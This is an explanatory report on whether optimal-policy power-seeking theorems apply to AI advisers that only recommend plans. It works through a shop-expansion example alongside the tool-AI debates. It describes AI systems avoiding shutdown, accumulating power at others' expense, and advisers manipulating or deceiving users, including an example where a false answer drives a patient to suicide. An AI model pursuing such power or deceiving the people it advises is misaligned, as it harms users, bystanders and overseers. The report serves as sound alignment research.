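# Whether formal power-seeking theorems extend to optimal plans recommended to humans

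## The question: an optimizer that recommends instead of acting

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results showing that in many environments, for most of the goals an agent could have, the best choice keeps the agent in operation, keeps its options open or gives it more control. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves the best known of these theorems, which is about an agent that picks an action and then takes it. A lot of planning software only recommends an action, and a person decides what to do.

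Suppose a shop owner asks a program of this kind for the best plan for her business. This year she can close permanently, stay as she is, or expand into the empty unit next door. If she stays, she can later keep trading or sell to a neighbour. If she expands, she can later run the larger shop, sell it, or let half of it to a tenant. That makes six possible endings: one after closing, two after staying, and three after expanding. The program ranks the plans by some objective, prints the best one with an explanation, and stops.

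If most objectives make power-seeking optimal for an agent, do most objectives also make power-seeking plans the best ones to recommend?

An optimizer that recommends a plan raises a different question from one that acts, because its owner decides whether to carry out the plan. She may ignore it or follow only part of it, and any power that results may be hers rather than the program's. The question also leaves unspecified what the program ranks.

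### States, policies and plans

The theorems mostly use a Markov decision process (MDP), a model made of states, actions, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A state describes the situation, such as "small shop, still trading". An action is a choice available in a state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, including states the owner will probably never reach.

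An objective is the function that does the ranking. For the shop it can be as simple as six numbers, one for each ending. When an objective scores the states of an MDP, researchers call it a reward function, and the value of a policy $\pi$ under a reward function $R$, starting from state $s$, is

$$V_R^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ when someone follows $\pi$ from $s$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal for $R$ if no other policy has a higher value. Power, for Turner and colleagues, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and an action seeks power if it leads to states where the agent has more of that ability. Expanding looks like power-seeking in this sense and closing looks like the opposite.

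The program hands over a plan, which can be fixed or conditional. A fixed plan is a list of steps, such as signing the lease in March, knocking through the wall in April, and hiring in May. It doesn't cover what to do if the bank refuses the loan in March. A conditional plan could be to sign if the loan comes through, and otherwise to stay put and apply again in the autumn. A conditional plan that covers every state is a policy. The best fixed plan does as well as the best conditional one when chance plays no part, but can do worse otherwise.

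In this report, the adviser is the system that outputs the plan and takes no other action. The executor is the person or organization that receives the plan and may carry out all, part or none of it.

With these in hand the difference between the two problems is easy to write down. An agent looks for the policy with the highest $V_R^{\pi}$. An adviser looks for the plan $p$ with the highest score

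$$\mathbb{E}\left[u(\text{ending}) \mid \text{the executor receives } p\right],$$

where $u$ is the objective over endings. Every plan, once it reaches an executor, produces an outcome lottery, meaning a probability distribution over endings. If the owner follows advice half the time and otherwise just keeps trading, then "expand and run the larger shop" is a coin flip between the larger shop and the small one.

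"Best plan" can also mean the plan that would do best if somebody carried it out exactly, whatever the owner's habits. The designer chooses which kind of plan an adviser computes, and people who argue about advisory systems often have different kinds in mind.

### Instrumental convergence, with and without an agent

The informal idea behind the theorems is instrumental convergence. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the standard statement, that some intermediate aims would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom credits Stephen Omohundro with the pioneering papers on the subject. His first example is self-preservation. An agent with a goal about the future can often help achieve it if the agent still exists then, which gives it a reason to keep existing even if it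 doesn't value survival for its own sake.

The wording is about agents throughout, and the self-preservation argument depends on that, because it assumes that whoever has the goal will also perform the later actions. In the shop, the planning program has the goal, but people carry out the plan. Many objectives for the business require the business to survive, because a closed shop can't be sold or extended next year. It is much less clear that they require the program to survive, since its work may be finished once it has printed the plan.

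Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into the claim that some things would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed and the claim that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those things. Thorstad thinks the second claim is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals at once and won't sacrifice all the others to one. For example, money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. A catastrophe would further require agents to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

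Recommending a plan falls between calculating what would be useful and acting on it. The adviser ranks plans by an objective, and nobody pursues anything until the owner calls the landlord. But the adviser also selects one plan over all the others and gives it to a person who asked for it because she means to act. The restraint that kept Thorstad out of the bank has to come from some part of this arrangement. It could come from the objective, if that counts harm to other people, or from the owner, if she reads the plan and refuses to carry it out.

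### The tool AI proposal

People have long hoped that a system which only answers would be safer than one which acts. The simplest argument is that a system with no means of acting can't act against anyone, and people are always free to ignore what it tells them. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, traces this reasoning through more than a decade of work on "boxing", the practice of making a system safe by restricting its interface. The paper notes that people have worried about this reasoning from the beginning, because the person who reads the answers acts on them.

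*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) contains the most influential version of the proposal. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing an organization that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his main objections was that it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by things like distance and traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change some settings and get another. The software has no goal that would be served by tricking the user into taking a particular road.

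Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool using two short instruction sets. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximize a parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including what A is, its probable intermediate effects, and which other actions also score well. Since neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximize anything in the world, he thought it was a category error to describe such a program as wanting something, and he saw no reason to expect its summaries to deceive. He also thought, though without high confidence, that intelligence inherently involves scoring options before executing one, and that a programmer could therefore always leave out the execution.

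This is a good argument against the worry that the program will manipulate its user, but it bears less directly on power-seeking. The tool and the agent share the step that picks A, and the theorems are about what that step picks. A program that never misleads its user could still report that the highest-scoring plan for the shop is to buy up the street.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the organization under review, replied later that year, and much of his reply concerned the tool's second step, "Summarize this for the user." A program needs a criterion for what makes one summary better than another. If the criterion is how closely the user's beliefs end up matching reality, the program selects its outputs for their effect on a person's mind. If the criterion is how good the final outcome is, a false summary may score higher than a true one if it leads the user to do the right thing.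 A commenter had given the example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which removes the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that people may be unable to check a recommendation. If a program recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer, they may have no way to verify that the protein folds as predicted, so they would be deciding blindly whether to refuse. He left open the possibility that planning systems might turn out to be the best design. He also admitted that he had tried to work out what is gained, and how much, when a human approves a machine's suggestion, and hadn't got very far.

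### Ngo and Yudkowsky in 2021

The argument resumed in September 2021, in a long online conversation between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI. Ngo distinguished "solving intellectual problems" from "achieving outcomes in the world". He suggested that a system trained mainly to predict or to prove theorems might come to understand the world far better than people do, while lacking most of the machinery that humans use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI affects the world, so calling a task intellectual doesn't make it safe if the output can start a dangerous chain of events.

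Ngo later asked about a system that only writes its plans down for humans to look at. Yudkowsky responded by asking what criterion it would use to select the plans. He saw no obvious difference in safety between a superintelligent system sending DNA strings for tiny machines it had designed straight to a laboratory and a human reading those strings off a screen and retyping them into an email.

Ngo then refined the case to a planner that takes any situation and any goal, real or imaginary, and returns a plan that would work there. Yudkowsky conceded that such a planner would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous, because someone would only have to give it the real world as the situation. Ngo fell back on suggesting that training could perhaps produce systems that put nearly all their effort into the problem and very little into manipulating the people who carry out the plan,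 especially if the systems could output only a short, high-level description. Yudkowsky doubted that a plan that simple could accomplish anything people couldn't have planned for themselves.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, summarized the exchange that November and thought that having humans carry out the plan added more safety than Yudkowsky allowed. Shah argued that a written plan can cause a disaster only if it is too complicated for the people following it to notice where it leads, so the danger begins at a higher level of intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that a plan too weak to do great harm when humans carry it out would also be too weak to do the great good people wanted from it.

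A fair amount of this disagreement is about what sort of system one gets by training it with rewards for good answers, and Ngo's best points concern that question. The two were closer on what a sufficiently strong plan would contain. Ngo agreed that in the limit of advanced capability, one has to reason mainly from the work the system is doing rather than how it does it. The theorems apply at that limit because they assume optimal policies, so they could put Yudkowsky's side of the exchange on firmer ground than intuition. He had illustrated his claim with paperclips and nanomachines, but those examples don't show that it holds for most objectives. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* restates the claim in terms of the space of all writable plans.

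### Three things "power-seeking plan" can mean

When the program tells the shop owner to expand, it may be recommending a power-seeking plan in any of three senses. An argument for one sense is easily mistaken for an argument for another.

The plan may gain power for the executor. The owner ends up with a bigger shop and can do more with it, which is often what she hoped for when she asked.

A recommended plan may gain power for the adviser. Suppose a program's plan for a shop includes moving the accounts, the ordering and next year's decisions onto that same program. More of what happens in the shop then depends on the program's outputs, whether or not the shop grows.

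The plan may instead take power from third parties. The unit next door was the last empty one on the street, so a baker who had been saving for it now has nowhere to go.

In Oberman's model, the executor's power and the adviser's can differ widely. The human's power is what the person can still guarantee whatever messages the adviser sends. The adviser's power is how far its messages can move events away from what the person would have done anyway. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions, finds them reliable, stops checking them, and after a year can't reconstruct the route alone, even though the driver's goals never changed. Oberman proves that if the adviser can recommend anything the human could have done unaided, then in any given situation, as a larger share of behavior follows the advice, the adviser's power never falls and the human's never rises.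 So the shop owner may have more endings to choose from after the expansion, but less control over the choice as she gets used to doing what the program recommends.

There is some experimental evidence about effects on third parties. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to help one user in small grid worlds that also contained a bystander. They measured each person's empowerment, roughly how much that person's own actions determine which states come next, and compared it with what a reference assistant would have left them. Depending on the conditions, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in between 27% and 96% of randomly generated environments, although its objective didn't refer to the bystander. With the layouts held fixed, the rate still varied a great deal with the assistant's objective. These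 assistants moved boxes themselves instead of only giving advice, so the percentages can't be applied to the shop. But there too, a plan can be good for the person who asked for it and bad for the baker without anyone intending to harm the baker.

In the theorems, the same agent chooses a plan and carries it out, so one can prove that it gains power without specifying in which role. Other people, if they appear at all, are part of the environment. When a program recommends a plan and its owner carries it out, we also have to specify who gains power.

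## What the optimal-policy theorems prove

Turner and colleagues prove their theorems by holding an environment fixed, varying the objective, and counting how often each action is optimal. This requires a description of the environment that leaves out the objective, and a precise definition of "most objectives", which is not obvious.

### The environment without rewards

Turner and colleagues start with an MDP that has finitely many states and actions but no rewards, then add a reward function. For an environment with eight states, a reward function is a list of eight numbers, and changing the list doesn't change the environment.

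The paper's main example has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can shut down, go left or go right. Shutdown is a terminal state, so the agent can never leave it. The left side has an entrance, an upper state and a lower state. The agent can stay in the lower state indefinitely, but from the upper state it must return to the lower one at the next step. The right side is the same, except that the agent can also stay in the upper state.

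To compare what an agent can do from different places, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by the states it visits. The visit distribution of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right],$$

where $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a vector with a 1 in the place of the state at step $t$ and 0 everywhere else. The sum records how much time the agent spends in each state, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying this vector by the list of rewards $\mathbf{r}$ gives the value of the policy, $V_R^{\pi}(s) = \mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) \cdot \mathbf{r}$. Everything about the environment is now in $\mathbf{f}$ and everything about the objective is in $\mathbf{r}$.

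The shutdown state has only one visit distribution, since the agent stays there whatever it does. The lower state on the right has three, because the agent can stay, move up and stay there, or go back and forth forever. Going back and forth is never the only best option, because if the two states have different rewards, the agent does better to settle in the one with the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such an option dominated and can ignore it in their results.

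### POWER

The paper's measure of power is how well an optimal agent would do from a state, averaged over many objectives:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V_R^{*}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V_R^{*}$ is the value of an optimal policy and $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and the total reward grows without limit.

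Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state gets only that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent in the lower state on the right can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so its POWER is 2/3. The lower state on the left falls in between, because when the upper state has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step. Its POWER is $(2/3 + \gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$, which is close to 7/12 for a very patient agent.

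The same calculation works for the shop if we assume for now that a single agent both plans for it and runs it. The closed shop has POWER 1/2, the small shop, with two possible endings, has 2/3, and the larger shop, with three, has 3/4. By this measure, expanding is the most power-seeking choice and closing is the least.

This measure depends on the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only the reward function that gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else, shutdown has the highest POWER of any state. The numbers above come from one distribution, and someone who expected different objectives could get different numbers. Turner and colleagues wanted results that hold whatever distribution one starts from.

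### What "most objectives" means

Each of the shop's six endings is permanent. Suppose the agent cares only about which one it ends up in, and the endings have six different values, say the numbers from 1 to 6. There are 720 ways to assign these values.

| Choice | Endings it leads to | Assignments in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Close | closed | 120 |
| Stay | keep trading; sell to a neighbour | 240 |
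| Expand | run the larger shop; sell it; let half to a tenant | 360 |

Each ending has the top value in 120 of the assignments, and the best choice is the one that leads to the top value. So the number of assignments in which a choice is best is 120 times the number of endings it can lead to. These counts would be the same with any other six distinct values.

The 720 assignments make up an orbit, which is the set of all variants of an objective that one gets by permuting which outcomes have which values. A distribution over objectives has an orbit too, since one can apply the same permutation to every objective in it. Turner and colleagues write $f_1 \ge_{\text{most}} f_2$ when, for every distribution $\mathcal{D}$,

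$$\left|\{\mathcal{D}' \in \text{orbit}(\mathcal{D}) : f_1(\mathcal{D}') > f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\right| \;\ge\; \left|\{\mathcal{D}' \in \text{orbit}(\mathcal{D}) : f_1(\mathcal{D}') < f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\right|.$$

The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ can be the POWER of two states, or the probabilities that two actions are optimal. The paper compares the definition to a vote in which each variant in an orbit counts as a vote for the function with the higher value, and ties don't count. The relation holds if the favored function gets at least as many votes as the other in every orbit. Since $\mathcal{D}$ may contain just one reward function, the results cover individual objectives as well as distributions.

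"Most" is therefore a count of variants, not a probability. Turner and colleagues note that people may be more likely to specify some variants than others.

### The swap

All the proofs depend on one idea, which the shop example illustrates. In any assignment where closing is best, "closed" has the top value. Swapping the values of "closed" and "run the larger shop" gives the top value to an ending that only expansion leads to, so expanding becomes best. Repeating the swap restores the original assignment, so two different assignments can't turn into the same one. Each assignment where closing is best therefore has its own partner where expanding is best, which means expanding is best in at least as many assignments as closing is.

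The argument doesn't work in the other direction. If an assignment gives "sell the larger shop" the top value, exchanging the same two values as before leaves it with the top value, so expanding is still best.

We can compare Stay with Expand by pairing each of the agent's two endings after staying with a different one of the three after expanding, then swapping the values within each pair. "Keep trading" swaps with "run the larger shop", and "sell to a neighbour" swaps with "sell the larger shop". If staying was better before the swap, expanding is better afterwards, because its endings now include both of the values that staying's endings had.

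The general condition is that one set of options contains a copy of another. A set $B$ contains a copy of a set $A$ if some involution, which swaps states in pairs and leaves all others alone, turns every member of $A$ into a member of $B$. With visit distributions, the match must be exact, including how long the agent spends in each state and when.

Even when most distributions agree with each comparison, most may not agree with the whole ranking. In the shop, Expand is better than Stay in 432 of the 720 assignments, and Stay is better than Close in 480, but only 240 assignments satisfy both comparisons. Turner and colleagues make the same point about POWER in their example.

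### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 of the paper compares two actions, $a$ and $a'$, in the same state $s$. It assumes that the visit distributions available after $a$ contain a copy of those available after $a'$. Two conclusions follow, each with a further condition:

- If the agent can't get back to $s$ after taking $a'$, then $a$ seeks at least as much POWER as $a'$ for most bounded distributions over reward functions.
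- If the only way from $s$ to the states beyond $a$ and $a'$ is to take one of these two actions (or an action with identical effects), then $a$ is optimal at least as often as $a'$, for most distributions over reward functions.

Both conclusions hold for every discount rate, so they apply to impatient agents as well as patient ones. If $a$ also allows an option outside the copy that is uniquely best for at least one reward function, the reverse relations are false. In the paper's example, going right allows such an option because the agent can settle in the upper state.

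The swap relies on the condition about routes. If a third action also led to the states beyond $a$, exchanging rewards could improve that action too, and the agent might prefer it.

Expand and Stay satisfy all of these conditions. The exchange must now also swap the states "larger shop" and "small shop", since the agent passes through one or the other on the way. After that swap, everything the agent could do by staying matches, step for step, something it could do by expanding. So for most objectives, expanding is optimal at least as often as staying, even for an agent that cares mainly about next year.

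Close and Expand don't satisfy the condition. After closing, the agent enters its final state immediately, but after expanding, it spends a year in the larger shop before reaching any of the endings. No exchange of states can turn a path that visits one state into a path that visits two. If closing also took a year, because the business had to be wound up first, the two would match again. This small change to the story decides whether the proposition applies. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner called the condition "a pretty delicate graphical requirement".

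Turner gives the example of a trip to buy groceries. Before setting out, you can phone a friend to ask for a lift, or phone the same friend to say you never want to speak again. After the insult, you can still do everything you could have done otherwise, except get a lift. The options left after the insult therefore match some of the options you would have after asking for a lift, and for most goals you might have on the trip, insulting the friend is no better than asking.

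Turner and colleagues show that optimal agents do not necessarily seek POWER, even though POWER is the ability to do well. They describe an environment with uniform random rewards where one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. The move to the state with less POWER is optimal with probability 2/3, and the other with probability 1/3. On AXRP, Turner illustrated this with someone who can teleport to every place on Earth but one. Spending a moment on an upgrade would add the missing place and so increase the person's power slightly, but for nearly every destination it is best to go there at once.

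The shop example would have the same problem if the agent could expand and then shrink back to the small shop a year later. Expanding would keep every ending available and have the most POWER, but an agent that wanted a small-shop ending would do better to stay small. The result that expanding is usually optimal holds only if each choice rules out the endings of the other.

### Where patient agents end up

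The other main results avoid the timing problem by assuming the agent maximizes its average reward per step over an unlimited future. That average depends only on the state where the agent finally settles, or the cycle of states it ends up repeating, so what happens in the first few years doesn't affect it.

Turner and colleagues describe these long-run patterns by recurrent state distributions, which give the share of time the agent spends in each state in the limit:

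$$\mathbf{d}^{\pi,s} = \lim_{\gamma \to 1}\,(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma).$$

If an agent settles in one state, its distribution assigns 1 to that state, and if it alternates between two states, the distribution assigns one half to each. The paper's example has six such distributions: one for shutdown, two on the left and three on the right.

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run patterns, $D$ and $D'$, available from the same starting state. Suppose $D$ contains a copy of $D'$, and the patterns in the two sets share no states with any other undominated pattern that the agent could reach. Then, for most reward functions, a pattern in $D$ is optimal at least as often as a pattern in $D'$. If $D$ also contains an undominated pattern outside the copy, the reverse relation is false. The requirement about shared states, like the one about routes, ensures that exchanging rewards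 between $D$ and $D'$ does not change the value of the agent's other options.

Each ending is now its own pattern, with a 1 for that ending, and no two patterns share a state. The year the agent first spends in the larger shop therefore no longer matters. Swapping "closed" with any of the endings after expansion gives the required copy, so Theorem 6.13 applies to Close and Expand even though Proposition 6.9 didn't.

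Corollary 6.14 compares staying forever in one given state with all the other long-run patterns taken together. If the agent could settle in at least one other state, then for most reward functions the optimal pattern is among the others at least as often as it is staying in the given state. If there are two or more other such states, the reverse is false. In the shop, "closed" is the best ending in 120 assignments and something else is best in 600.

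The same is true of every ending, though. "Run the larger shop" is also best in only 120 assignments, so ending up there isn't optimal for most objectives either. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave it. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could stand still forever in the middle of a room. By the corollary, staying on that spot for good isn't optimal for most objectives, but the robot may well pass through it on the way to somewhere else. An agent can't pass through a terminal state, so if it is better off ending up somewhere else, it must never enter. This is how the paper gets from a result about final states to a result about avoiding shutdown.

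"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses the example of Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. The example keeps the game's rules but drops its scoring system. When a ghost is just to the player's left, moving left ends the game immediately, while any other move leaves thousands of long-run patterns possible. For most reward functions, not going left is optimal in the long run, even though most of them have nothing in common with the game's real score.

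Theorem 6.13 and its corollary describe where an agent ends up, and Turner and colleagues urge care in drawing conclusions about which actions it takes to get there. Such conclusions are safe when two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. The action with the larger set is then optimal at least as often and seeks more POWER. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. Signing a long lease or closing a business for good would be examples.

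### How strong the tendency is

"At least half" is a weak guarantee. It allows for an even split, and it stays the same whether expanding leads to three endings or three million. In the paper, Turner and colleagues asked whether a million different swaps, rather than one, would guarantee a stronger tendency.

Turner answered yes in a later blog post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. His argument again starts from an assignment in which closing is best. We can swap the value of "closed" with that of "run the larger shop", "sell the larger shop", or "let half to a tenant", which gives three different assignments in which expanding is best. Each can come from only one starting assignment, because the position of the top value shows which swap produced it, and undoing that swap gives the original back. So at least three assignments favor Expand for each one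 that favors Close.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give the general proof. If a set of options $B$ contains $n$ separate copies of a set $A$, then in every orbit

$$\frac{\text{variants in which } B \text{ is at least as good as } A}{\text{all variants}} \;\ge\; \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

For Expand and Close, $n$ is 3 and the bound is 3/4. When we compare only these two choices, Expand is better in 540 of the 720 assignments, which is exactly 3/4. Among all three choices, Expand is best in 360 assignments and Close in 120, also a ratio of three to one. Stay contains two copies of Close, so the bound for that pair is 2/3, and Stay is better than Close in 480 of the 720 assignments. If one choice led to 500 times as many endings as another, the bound would be 500/501.

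The bound isn't always tight. Expand has three endings and Stay has two, and three endings can contain only one separate copy of Stay's pair. So the bound for Expand against Stay is 1/2, although the true share is 432 of 720, or 3/5. In the blog post, Turner conjectured a sharper rule for such cases, where the guaranteed share is the number of options on the larger side divided by the total on both sides, which gives 3/5 here. That is correct for the shop, because the highest of the five values falls equally often on each of the five endings.

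According to the post, this scaling is a reason to expect trouble in rich environments. In the real world, you can do trillions of things if you stay alive and very few if you don't, so nearly every variant of every objective would make survival optimal. The inference is correct given the theorem's assumptions, but $n$ depends on what the modeler decides to count as a separate ending.

### From states to outcome lotteries

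The results so far are about MDPs, but Turner later found that very little of the MDP structure is necessary. If the results depended on the details of that structure, they would be hard to apply to an adviser, because a program that prints a plan for a shop doesn't move from state to state collecting rewards.

In Turner and Tadepalli's version, there is a finite list of outcomes. An outcome can be a state, a whole sequence of states, or the arrival of a physical object. Each option is an outcome lottery, written as a vector $\mathbf{x}$ with one probability for each outcome. The objective is a vector $\mathbf{u}$ with one value for each outcome, and the expected value of a lottery is $\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{u}$. If $C$ is the finite menu of all available lotteries, then a set $B$ taken from it counts as optimal when

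$$\max_{\mathbf{x} \in B}\, \mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{u} \;\ge\; \max_{\mathbf{c} \in C}\, \mathbf{c} \cdot \mathbf{u}.$$

Suppose $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$, and each exchange that produces a copy leaves the menu $C$ unchanged as a whole. Then every orbit contains at least $n$ times as many variants in which $B$ is optimal and $A$ isn't as variants in which $A$ is optimal and $B$ isn't. As before, requiring the menu to stay the same prevents the exchange from improving some other option. The visit distributions of an MDP, once rescaled to add up to 1, are one kind of outcome lottery, so this result covers the earlier ones about which choices are optimal.

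The theorems allow for chance, provided the probabilities have the right pattern. If every attempt to sell the shop, small or large, succeeds nine times in ten and the shop otherwise keeps trading, then trying to sell the small shop is a lottery with probability 0.9 on "sell to a neighbour" and 0.1 on "keep trading". Exchanging the two small-shop endings with the corresponding large-shop endings turns this lottery into the one for trying to sell the larger shop. Expand still contains a copy of Stay, and the menu as a whole is unchanged.

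This version of the theorem needs only a finite menu of lotteries, a value for each outcome, and a procedure that picks a lottery with the highest expected value. It doesn't require anyone to take the chosen option, so it covers Karnofsky's tool as well as his agent. An adviser's plans also amount to lotteries over outcomes. Whether its menu of plans contains the necessary copies depends on both the plans and what the executor does with them.

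However, the values must be attached to outcomes. Turner pointed out on AXRP that if an objective can score an agent's entire history of actions and observations, the counts for any two actions are equal, at least in deterministic environments. Turner and Tadepalli also extend the results to several decision procedures that don't pick the best option, so expected-value maximization is sufficient but not necessary.

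### The limits of the results

Turner and colleagues write that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. Their theorems assume a finite environment, an agent that observes its full state, and a policy that is exactly optimal. Most real tasks are only partly observable, and learned policies are rarely optimal. The version with outcome lotteries doesn't require the agent to observe everything, since a lottery can also describe what happens to a poorly informed agent. But the menu still has to be finite, and Turner and Tadepalli say they don't see how to apply their theorem to partially observable problems with infinitely many states.

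The results on long-run patterns assume an agent that gives the distant future its full weight ($\gamma = 1$). POWER changes smoothly as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at $\gamma = 1$ also does so when $\gamma$ is very close to 1. The paper leaves the corresponding result about which actions are optimal to future work.

The symmetry condition is probably the most restrictive in practice. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance in the environment can make it hard to satisfy. Suppose that expanding the shop carries a 30% risk of bankruptcy, which leaves it closed, that staying carries no such risk, and that the six values are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and −100. No exchange of endings turns the safe lotteries of staying into the risky ones of expanding, so the theorem doesn't apply, and its conclusion is also false in this case. Staying has the higher expected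 value in 396 of the 720 assignments, and expanding in the other 324. Expanding still leads to more endings, but in many assignments the risk of being left with the closed shop outweighs that advantage.

A very small irregularity should matter less. In the AXRP interview, Turner suspected that a slightly weaker version of the conclusions would still hold if one probability changed by 0.0001. This is plausible for the shop, where a tiny risk of bankruptcy could change the ranking only if two choices were already close or one value was extremely bad. But this was an informal expectation, and the paper leaves "almost similar" sets of options to future work.

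*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) agrees that there is something importantly right in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but objects that the power-seeking theorems make substantial assumptions about the decision situations an agent faces. Turner was harsher in a note added to the blog post in May 2023, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", on the grounds that reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal. The complaint about reward functions mainly concerns systems trained with rewards, which may not end up pursuing reward. It has less force against a planner that explicitly ranks plans by a written objective, since such a planner does try to maximize that objective.

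Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, the claim that would matter most for other people, which is that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents when $\gamma$ is close to 1. They offer this as an extrapolation and say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower others. Thorstad objects that even if agents tend to preserve their options, more argument is needed to show that they would take as many resources as possible. Thorstad adds that disempowering people might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The proofs count what the agent can reach without measuring what anyone else loses, so expanding the shop would be best in 360 of the 720 assignments whether or not a baker had been saving for the empty unit.

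## Plans carried out to the letter

The easiest executor to analyse is one who carries out every plan exactly as written. With such an executor, the theorems seem to apply to advice almost unchanged:

1. The theorems compare the outcome lotteries that different choices make available.
2. Nothing in them depends on who makes the moves.
3. If the executor follows plans exactly, an adviser can bring about the same lotteries by recommending as an agent could by acting.
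4. So a choice is the best one to recommend for just as many objectives as it is optimal for an agent.

If the owner always carries out the plan she receives, the counts for the shop stay the same, and the best plan begins with expanding in 360 of the 720 assignments. The plan that scores highest once she has received it is also the plan that would do best if somebody carried it out, so it doesn't matter which of the two the adviser computes.

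A visit distribution depends on the policy, the starting state, and the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another. Turner and colleagues write about an agent throughout, but the visit distribution is the same if one person reads a policy aloud and another performs it. POWER is a property of a state, and its definition does not specify who holds that power.

The claim that exact execution leaves the lotteries unchanged depends on three further conditions. First, handing over the plan must affect outcomes only through the steps the owner then takes. If the landlord hears that the owner has been asking about expansion and raises her rent, she faces worse terms than an agent that chose its plan in private. Second, the owner must be able to observe whatever the plan depends on. The agent in an MDP sees the full state, but the owner can't follow a plan to cut prices whenever the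 rival shop is losing money if she never sees its accounts. Third, the adviser must be able to write down every policy the owner could follow, which it can't always do if it only produces lists of steps.

### Whose actions the model contains

The argument also assumes that the actions in the model are the ones open to the owner, who can close, stay or expand. The program can only print text.

The terminal state in the shop example is a closed shop, so the result about shutdown implies that plans to close for good are rarely the best ones. It implies nothing about keeping the program running. We can add the program to the model by letting the owner cancel her subscription after reading the plan. If she can reach all the same endings without it, cancelling and renewing are equally good for every objective. If some endings require further advice, cancelling rules them out, and renewing (if it's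 free) is at least as good for every objective and better for some.

The owner's abilities also determine how strong the tendency is. If she couldn't manage a larger shop, expanding would lead to two endings instead of three, and it would be best in exactly as many assignments as staying. A program that could trade online around the clock might have thousands of endings available that she doesn't, though she can sign a lease and it can't. Applying the theorems to advice therefore requires counting the endings that the executor can bring about. A very capable adviser adds to that count only by finding plans that the executor could already have carried out.

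### Fixed lists and conditional plans

When nothing is random, a fixed list of moves does as well as a conditional plan, because the adviser can follow a policy from the starting state and write down each move. In a finite environment, such a policy eventually returns to a state it has already visited and then repeats itself. Even a plan for an unlimited future can therefore be a finite list that ends with an instruction to keep repeating the last few steps. Nothing was random in the original shop, so everything the theorems imply about it also holds for fixed lists.

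Chance makes a difference because a list can't respond to news. Suppose the owner stays, and next year she will learn how much she would gain by trading on and how much by selling to a neighbour. Each amount is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A conditional plan can have her wait and take the larger one. Both numbers are below $x$ with probability $x^2$, so the larger has density $2x$, and on average she gets

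$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X_1, X_2)] = \int_0^1 x \cdot 2x \, dx = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

A fixed list has to include one of the two options in advance, and that option is worth 1/2 on average. For an owner who follows fixed lists, having two options is therefore worth no more than having one.

These numbers equal the POWER of the small shop and the closed shop, but the randomness has a different source. POWER averages over objectives, and the planner knows the objective before choosing. An adviser that writes fixed lists also knows the objective, so in a world without chance it can still pick the better of two endings. It loses only the value of information that arrives after it writes the plan.

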